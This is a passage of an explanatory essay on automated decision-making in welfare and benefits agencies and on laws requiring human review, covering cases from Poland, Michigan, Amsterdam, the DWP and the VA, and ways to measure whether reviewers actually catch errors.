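The official count may also miss some disagreement. A clerk who thought someone belonged in the second profile could have steered the interview towards answers that produced it, as some of the pretrial officers Riley interviewed did, and the computer would then have recorded agreement. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation, drew on statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people for its report on profiling, but a count of changed profiles cannot show whether clerks influenced the answers.

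Unemployed people had no good way to correct the result either. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska argue in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling excluded large numbers of people from employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. AlgorithmWatch reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be in the third profile. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner took the system to the Constitutional Tribunal, mainly because parliament had not set out in law what data it could use. The tribunal ruled against the government in 2018 on the question of legal authority, and job centres stopped profiling the following year. The ruling did not depend on whether the profiles were accurate or whether the clerks reviewed them properly.

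### Who took the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control. She compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator's blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the crew of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly in confusing conditions.

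Caseworkers mostly did not take the blame for these failures, which suggests that benefit systems do not work in the same way. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 over the childcare benefits scandal. In Australia, frontline staff had warned their managers about false debts, and in 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had breached the code of conduct.

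The Michigan lawsuit comes closer to what Elish describes, at least at the start. The plaintiffs sued three contractors and 19 staff members. One of the staff members, Debra Singleton, ran the unit that collected overpayments. She played no part in deciding who had committed fraud and said she had no power to stop collections. In 2021 the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan dismissed the claims against her and two other managers because they had not approved or knowingly accepted the policies at issue.

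The courts protected the managers with the least control, but the agency's director and its head of policy initially remained in the case. The head of policy testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* records that an appeals court held both officials immune in 2023. The court found that no earlier case had clearly established that the notices and appeal procedures these four claimants received were inadequate. It did not decide whether the officials had violated anyone's rights.

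Claimants suffered first and most. In all three countries, officials treated a gap in the records as evidence of dishonesty and left claimants to prove otherwise. Elish's idea explains little of this because it concerns operators. It may fit a single dramatic error better than thousands of small ones. If a child dies after a screener decides not to send an investigator, newspapers can name the screener, but no one clerk could plausibly have caused 40,000 false findings of fraud.

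### Losing the skill to decide

When an agency automates decisions, its staff may lose the ability to make them well. Michigan lost experience by laying off investigators. An agency can also lose experience without layoffs, because staff practise less and newcomers never learn.

The best recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those examined without it afterwards. The fall is worrying because the doctors were experienced. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affected the result.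 Doctors may also have been busier in the second period.

Finding a growth on a screen is a different skill from judging whether a claimant meant to deceive, and no comparable study of benefits staff seems to exist. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes an older case that is closer to office work. An accounting firm stopped using software for managing fixed assets and discovered that its accountants no longer understood the task well enough to do it themselves, a decline nobody had noticed while the software was working.

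Case splitting in particular can erode officers' skills. If a program clears all the simple claims, experienced officers see only difficult ones, and new officers have no easy cases to learn on. In the example of the agency with 10,000 claims, officials were right on 76 percent of the unsure ones. If their accuracy fell to 64 percent after a few years, they would be no better than the program, and the agency would be paying for 1,000 hours of work that did not improve accuracy. The agency could detect this decline by having staff decide a small random sample of all claims without the program, which would also keep them in practice.

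### A model that Amsterdam tested and dropped

Amsterdam tried to avoid the mistakes of the childcare benefits scandal when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate further. A joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). The model used 15 characteristics, excluding nationality and gender, and could show caseworkers which ones had contributed to a score. The city also consulted outside experts and a council representing welfare recipients, and the council opposed the project.

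The first version wrongly flagged applicants with non-Dutch backgrounds more often than Dutch ones. Developers corrected this by changing the weights given to the past cases the model learned from. In 2023 the city tried the model for three months on about 1,600 real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did without being better at finding the applications that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned it.

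The safeguards worked in that Amsterdam stopped using the model after it failed its test, but they did not produce a fair model. The bias changed direction, which suggests that a correction based on old cases may not hold for new applicants, although groups within 1,600 applications are small enough for chance to play a part. If Amsterdam had relied on its design documents and bias tests, the model would have looked ready. The pilot mattered more than any earlier check because it compared the model with the caseworkers it was supposed to help.

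Smart Check became known because journalists got unusual access to it. Other cities may have dropped similar models after a disappointing trial without telling anyone, and some may have kept models that would have failed a trial.

### Choosing claims for review in Britain

In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a model that helps choose which claims to review for Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. The department said staff would make all the decisions, but researchers warned that some claimants might be at a disadvantage.

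The reviews check whether someone is receiving the right amount. They can show that the department is paying too little as well as too much, according to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*. The model's task therefore differs from that of MiDAS, which went straight from a discrepancy to a penalty.

The promise that staff will decide covers only what happens after the model selects claimants for review. Suppose it selects 2,000 people from one group of 100,000 claimants and 4,000 from another group of the same size, and one in ten of those selected has an incorrect claim. Even if staff decide every case correctly, they will have reviewed 1,800 people in the first group and 3,600 in the second whose claims were correct. Those people may have had to find old bank statements and worry about losing their income. A human reviewer cannot undo that, so the department has to check whether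 the selection is fair separately from whether the decisions are.

In October 2026 a Conservative MP, Ben Spencer, asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what share were upheld, and how the results differed by protected characteristic. The department gave no figures on referrals and replied that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The word "directly" leaves room for a process in which a model chooses a claim for review and a member of staff then refers it to investigators. The answer is compatible with the test, but an MP reading it could easily have concluded that no model influenced who came under suspicion.

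An older DWP model, in use since 2021, uses machine learning to identify risky requests for advances on a first Universal Credit payment. DWP told a parliamentary committee in a letter that staff had rejected around 7,000 requests the model identified, saving less than £5 million over three years. That is at most about £700 per rejection, though the department believes its wider controls prevented much more fraud. These numbers alone do not show whether the model chose well, because that also depends on how many requests it flagged. Staff would have rejected 70 percent of the flagged requests if there were 10,000, but only 10 percent if there were 70,000.

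The Guardian reported in December 2024 that an internal assessment of that model had found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The chair of the Public Accounts Committee, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, has since called on departments to be "upfront and transparent" about machine learning, as quoted by Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

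The live test could answer most of these questions if the department mixed randomly chosen claims with those the model selects and did not tell reviewers which were which. The department could then check whether the model finds more incorrect claims, including underpayments, than random selection does, and whether it does so equally well for different groups. Reviewers who knew that some claims were chosen at random would also have less reason to assume, as Dutch officials could, that a family was on the list because it had done something wrong.

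## Rules that require human review, and whether agencies can meet them

Lawmakers often respond to failures like these by requiring a person to review the program's output. Such a rule protects people only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong answer and has time to look for one, but few laws require agencies to show that their reviewers meet either condition.

### Forty-one policies and one assumption

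Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and court rulings, and found three approaches. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stress that a person must keep discretion, and ten of those concern American risk scores for courts and child protection. Seven require "meaningful" human involvement. They don't define the word precisely, but they suggest that a reviewer needs to understand how the algorithm works, have the authority and competence to disagree with it, and routinely weigh all the relevant information.

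Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. An office can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding an employee who approves everything. The ban also changes nothing in most courts and child protection agencies, where a person already makes the final decision. Twelve of the laws let people request human intervention after an automated decision, but many people will not know they can ask, and some will have lost their income before anyone reviews the decision.

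Wider discretion doesn't help if reviewers use it badly. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants. Police in London made the opposite mistake with a live facial recognition system, judging its matches correct three times as often as they were. Green also sees little hope in better explanations, which have sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias has persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine's output.

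Green also argues that these rules make faulty systems acceptable, because everyone assumes a reviewer will catch the mistakes. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence can't improve sentencing.

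In Detroit, police arrested a man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The vendors and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green thinks the people who chose the system were more responsible than the officers who used it. He argues that if an algorithm has to be overridden very often, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

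### Evidence before adoption

Before an agency could use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, Green would require it to justify the algorithm in a published report and get approval from the public or an elected body. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it has proved in rigorous tests and how much the decision requires individual judgment.

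| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If people would work with the algorithm, the agency would also need evidence that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests starting with quick experiments on ordinary people, then testing practitioners in a laboratory, and monitoring them after launch, including whether their overrides of the algorithm differ by race. Until the agency has this evidence, everyone should assume that the oversight does not work.

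For the approval stage, he points to Cambridge, Massachusetts. Since 2018 its departments have had to publish a report on any new surveillance technology and get the city council's consent after a public meeting. Federal agencies could follow the procedure they already use to publish draft regulations and answer comments.

### Where Green's case is weaker

Green wrote before the randomised child protection trials in Colorado and Northampton, in which children fared better when staff could see a score, which they were free to disagree with. Those results make it hard to argue that human discretion never improves on an algorithm. They don't show that the 41 policies work, though, because a county could comply with nearly all of them without running a trial.

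The Colorado trial also raises a problem for Green's procedure. Teams there investigated the same share of children with the score as without it, and the benefit showed up only in hospital records. A laboratory test in which caseworkers read old files might well have found no improvement, and the county would have had to drop a tool that seems to have protected children. A better rule might let an agency run a small randomised trial on real cases once laboratory tests have found no sign of harm.

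Green's default is also open to question. When the evidence is missing, he would usually leave the decision to people without requiring proof that they decide well. The temporary employees who valued property in Dakar would not have passed the tests he sets for algorithms. An agency's report should therefore include its staff's accuracy without the algorithm.

Schmitz and Bryson also reply, in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025), that AI does not necessarily create what they call "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility disappears. They argue that ethics sinks result from badly designed institutions or technology. They would require clear lines of human accountability and staff who can verify that the system works, and would bar AI where it would weaken an agency's legitimacy or its long-term capacity to govern.

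Green would probably accept the first requirement and doubt the second. But verifying a system differs from judging one case. A caseworker can seldom tell that a single risk score is five points too high, while an analyst who compares a thousand scores with later outcomes can tell that they run too high on average. Allegheny County's staff did resist some faulty scores, which Green acknowledges as an exception, but the fault lasted more than a year, and a routine check of the database might have found it in a week.

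### When a score is already the decision

The best-known rule against solely automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and, most important for public offices, decisions that a national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. European regulators have said that the rule still applies when a person's involvement is only a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data.

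In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. If the court had agreed, the applicant might have been unable to get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not have counted as the decision-maker and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

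The case involved private companies, but the reasoning seems to extend to a public office that gets a risk score from a contractor or another department. An office whose staff almost never change the program's answer, like the Polish job centres, would struggle to argue that the answer is only advice, but a child protection team could easily argue this if it investigates high-scoring and low-scoring children equally often.

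The test can mislead when a program is accurate. Suppose a program is right in 98 of 100 cases, and an official finds and corrects both mistakes. She agrees with it 98 percent of the time, but so does a colleague who reads nothing and overrides two cases at random. A court that looked only at how often officials follow the score could not tell the two officials apart, and it might push the first to disagree more than she should.

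### What the EU's AI Act will require

Article 14 of the AI Act is more specific about the reviewer. It covers "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits and those that help judges apply the law. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
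- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

Article 26 requires the office using the system to assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This addresses some of what went wrong in the Netherlands, where reviewers did not know why the program had flagged a family. But neither article requires an office to measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch, even though people who are fully aware of automation bias can still have it.

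The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the start of these duties for this group of systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that introduces a program in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design would therefore have more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied to it.

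Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm note, describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged. However, the amendments weakened employers' general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and employers now need only take measures to support that understanding. The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline revised in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Offices still have no official standard for adequate oversight.

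### Britain lets the machine decide, with conditions

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026, when the provisions on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations defining what qualifies.

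Most solely automated decisions are now lawful if the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin, which would cover many disability claims. For other decisions, human review might happen only after someone complains. Green's objection to such rights is stronger here than before, because they are now the main protection rather than a fallback.

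Public officials also have an older duty to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The House of Lords held this in a case, reported in 1977, between the education secretary and Tameside council. *AI in local decision making*, a guide for councils by the law firm Browne Jacobson, applies the duty to AI and says that an authority may struggle to defend its decision if it cannot explain where its key inputs came from or how good they are.

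This duty could cover a problem that data protection law misses. Suppose an asylum caseworker makes every decision herself but reads only a program's summary of the interview, which leaves out the applicant's account of being tortured. Her involvement is meaningful in that she weighed the case and could have decided either way, but she didn't know the most important fact. The Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) assesses two such tools against public law, data protection law and the duty to promote equality.

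How much an official must find out depends on the decision. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a recent case suggesting that, for some decisions to detain migrants, this duty is heavier than lawyers had thought. The law may change again. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to Parliament, has taken on a project about automated decisions by public bodies.

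### American guidance and a gap in coverage

The United States has no general law like Article 22. Federal agencies follow a memorandum, M-25-21, that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to start testing these systems before use, assessing their effects, monitoring them, training their operators, providing suitable human oversight and offering a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in particular cases.

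The memorandum is closer to Green's proposal than European law is, because it requires testing before use. But an agency could test the software thoroughly without testing whether staff notice its mistakes, and the memorandum does not require public approval.

| Rule | In force | What the reviewer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Consider all the relevant data and change the result |
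| AI Act, Article 14 | From December 2027 | Understand, interpret, override and stop the system, while aware of automation bias |
| UK data protection law | Since February 2026 | Take a meaningful part in the decision, or reconsider an automated one on request |
| UK duty to inform oneself | Yes | Obtain enough information to answer the right question |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Since April 2025, with a year to comply | Interpret the output after suitable training, and intervene |

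The AI Act and the American memorandum both exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people. They would probably not have covered Robodebt's income averaging or the logic trees in Michigan's MiDAS, although those programs did more documented harm than most machine learning has. European and British data protection law covers any automated processing of personal data, however simple the program.

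### Who is left to do the reviewing

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department had lost staff and contract support. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and then report back, but only if the agents had minimal privileges and the agency had analysed its networks, managed its risks well and monitored the tools continuously.

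Rojas was talking about IT tasks. When an agent maintains a network, continuous monitoring may be a reasonable substitute for approving each step, because staff can often detect a fault and reverse it. It is a poorer substitute in decisions about who gets food assistance, when the mistake is a refused claim and only the claimant notices. Even so, other departments face the same staff shortage.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) compensates people whose illnesses or injuries came from military service. At a congressional hearing on 13 July 2026, its acting deputy chief information officer, Robert Orifici, said that a trained employee decides every disability claim. Nikki Budzinski, a Democratic congresswoman, replied that cuts affecting 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 had made this harder to sustain, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks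 concerns from Congress*. She also said that the AI tools often produced incorrect information, and that VA punished employees who missed production targets while giving them unreliable software. VA had about 600,000 claims pending, 80 percent of them waiting for evidence.

Orifici's statement may be true but offer less protection than it seems to. Paul Shute, a former director of benefits automation at VA, told The War Horse, a military news site, that making the decision is among the quickest parts of the process. Most of the waiting time went to assembling and understanding the evidence, the part VA's tool speeds up. An examiner who decides from the records the tool selects will not see what it missed, and if she reads the whole file instead, she will lose the time the tool saves.

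Such omissions can matter a lot. In 2023, VA's inspector general found that an automated system had contributed to inaccurate ratings in 27 percent of high blood pressure claims (Kime, *VA's Automated Benefits System Made Errors*). In November 2026, VA employees were still describing mistakes that could delay or deny benefits (Hogan, 2026, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*).

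Orifici also spoke only about disability claims. For some claims by the families of veterans who have died, nobody reviews the automated result. The VA inspector general's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) found that at least 8,000 decisions or letters on these claims left out findings in the family's favour and had other faults, such as incomplete summaries of the evidence. At least 2 percent of decisions contained legal errors, leading to an estimated $2.7 million in improper payments. The review also found that VA checked the quality of automated claims less rigorously than it checked claims handled by staff.

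VA objected to any suggestion that the two kinds of claim need identical checklists, and the inspector general denied suggesting that they do. VA's objection is reasonable because programs and people make different mistakes, but this difference doesn't justify weaker checks on the program, which will repeat a faulty rule in every similar case until someone corrects it.

An automated system for burial benefits failed in another way. It refused some claims for the cost of transporting a veteran's body when it should have passed them to an employee, MeriTalk reports. The inspector general estimated that the system mishandled 79 percent of transport claims but handled 90 percent of burial allowances correctly. This was case splitting with a bad sorting rule. More skilled employees could not have prevented these refusals because the claims never reached them.

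VA intends to automate more. Sterling Thomas, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 367 uses of AI at the department in December 2025, up from 40 in 2023. In *VA Disability Benefits*, Thomas (2026) reports that VA expects generative AI to take on "preliminary adjudication" and warns that staff could find errors harder to detect because such systems are opaque. VA had still not fully carried out a 2021 GAO recommendation to evaluate how well it trains its claims processors.

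### Four hundred recommendations a day

A shortage of reviewers leaves less time for each case. Suppose a program makes 400 recommendations a day. At 10 minutes each, checking them takes about 67 staff hours, or roughly ten people working full time. At one minute each, it takes under 7 hours, which one person can manage. An agency could truthfully say that a person reviews every case at either pace.

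Suppose 20 of the 400 recommendations are wrong, and a reviewer catches 80 percent of the mistakes in the cases she checks for 10 minutes but only 10 percent in those she checks for one minute. An office with a single reviewer could also spend 10 minutes on each of just 40 cases.

| Review | Staff hours a day | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes on all 400 | 67 | 16 |
| One minute on all 400 | Under 7 | 2 |
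| Ten minutes on a random 40 | Under 7 | 1.6 on average |
| Ten minutes on the 40 least certain, if they contain half the mistakes | Under 7 | 8 |

For an office with one reviewer, the last arrangement is by far the best on these figures, though they don't count correct decisions that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. But 360 people would get a decision that no person had reviewed. In the EU, the office would need a law that authorised this and included safeguards. In Britain, it could usually go ahead if it gave people the required information and rights, unless the decision used sensitive data. An office that can't meet these conditions may instead have its reviewer spend one minute on every case, which satisfies the wording of many policies but catches a quarter as many mistakes.

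The random sample is still useful because it shows how often the program is wrong when its confidence appears high. If the reviewer took 5 of her 40 cases at random each day, the office would have a sample of about 100 cases after a month.

### How to tell whether a review is real

An office can measure how well its reviewers catch errors. Suppose two offices run the same program and plant 50 errors among its recommendations over a few months.

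| Measure | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time per case | 1 minute | 9 minutes |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 35% | 75% |
| Planted errors caught | 2 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, because the computer already records it. A very short time can prove that no review happened, as in Michigan, where the steps of a fraud decision were logged as passing within seconds. A long time doesn't prove that an official reviewed the file, since she may leave it open while she answers email.

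Agencies quote the override rate more often than any other figure, but it is the least informative by itself. Here it is the same in both offices. A rate near zero may mean that staff have given up or that the program is very good. Setting a target would make things worse. Staff can meet a minimum by overriding cases at random, and they can stay under a maximum by altering the inputs, as some pretrial officers in Virginia did.

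To find what share of overrides were right, the office needs a second, experienced official to decide a sample of those cases without knowing what the program or the reviewer chose. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, office A's overrides do more harm than good. The office should keep separate figures for each direction of override and each group of claimants.

Planted errors measure how often reviewers miss mistakes, which a count of overrides cannot measure. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners watch. With only 50 planted errors, office B's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 81 percent, but that is precise enough to distinguish it from office A. The office also has to count how many correct recommendations its reviewers overturn, because someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error. It must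 also withdraw the planted cases before they affect anyone's payments.

The planted errors should resemble errors that have hurt people, such as a missing medical record, a debt that belongs to someone with the same name, or a year's income spread evenly over 26 fortnights. Staff who follow an unlawful rule will not flag the averaged income as an error, so someone outside the unit should choose the errors and mark the answers. An office that gets office A's results should not tell claimants that a person has checked their case.
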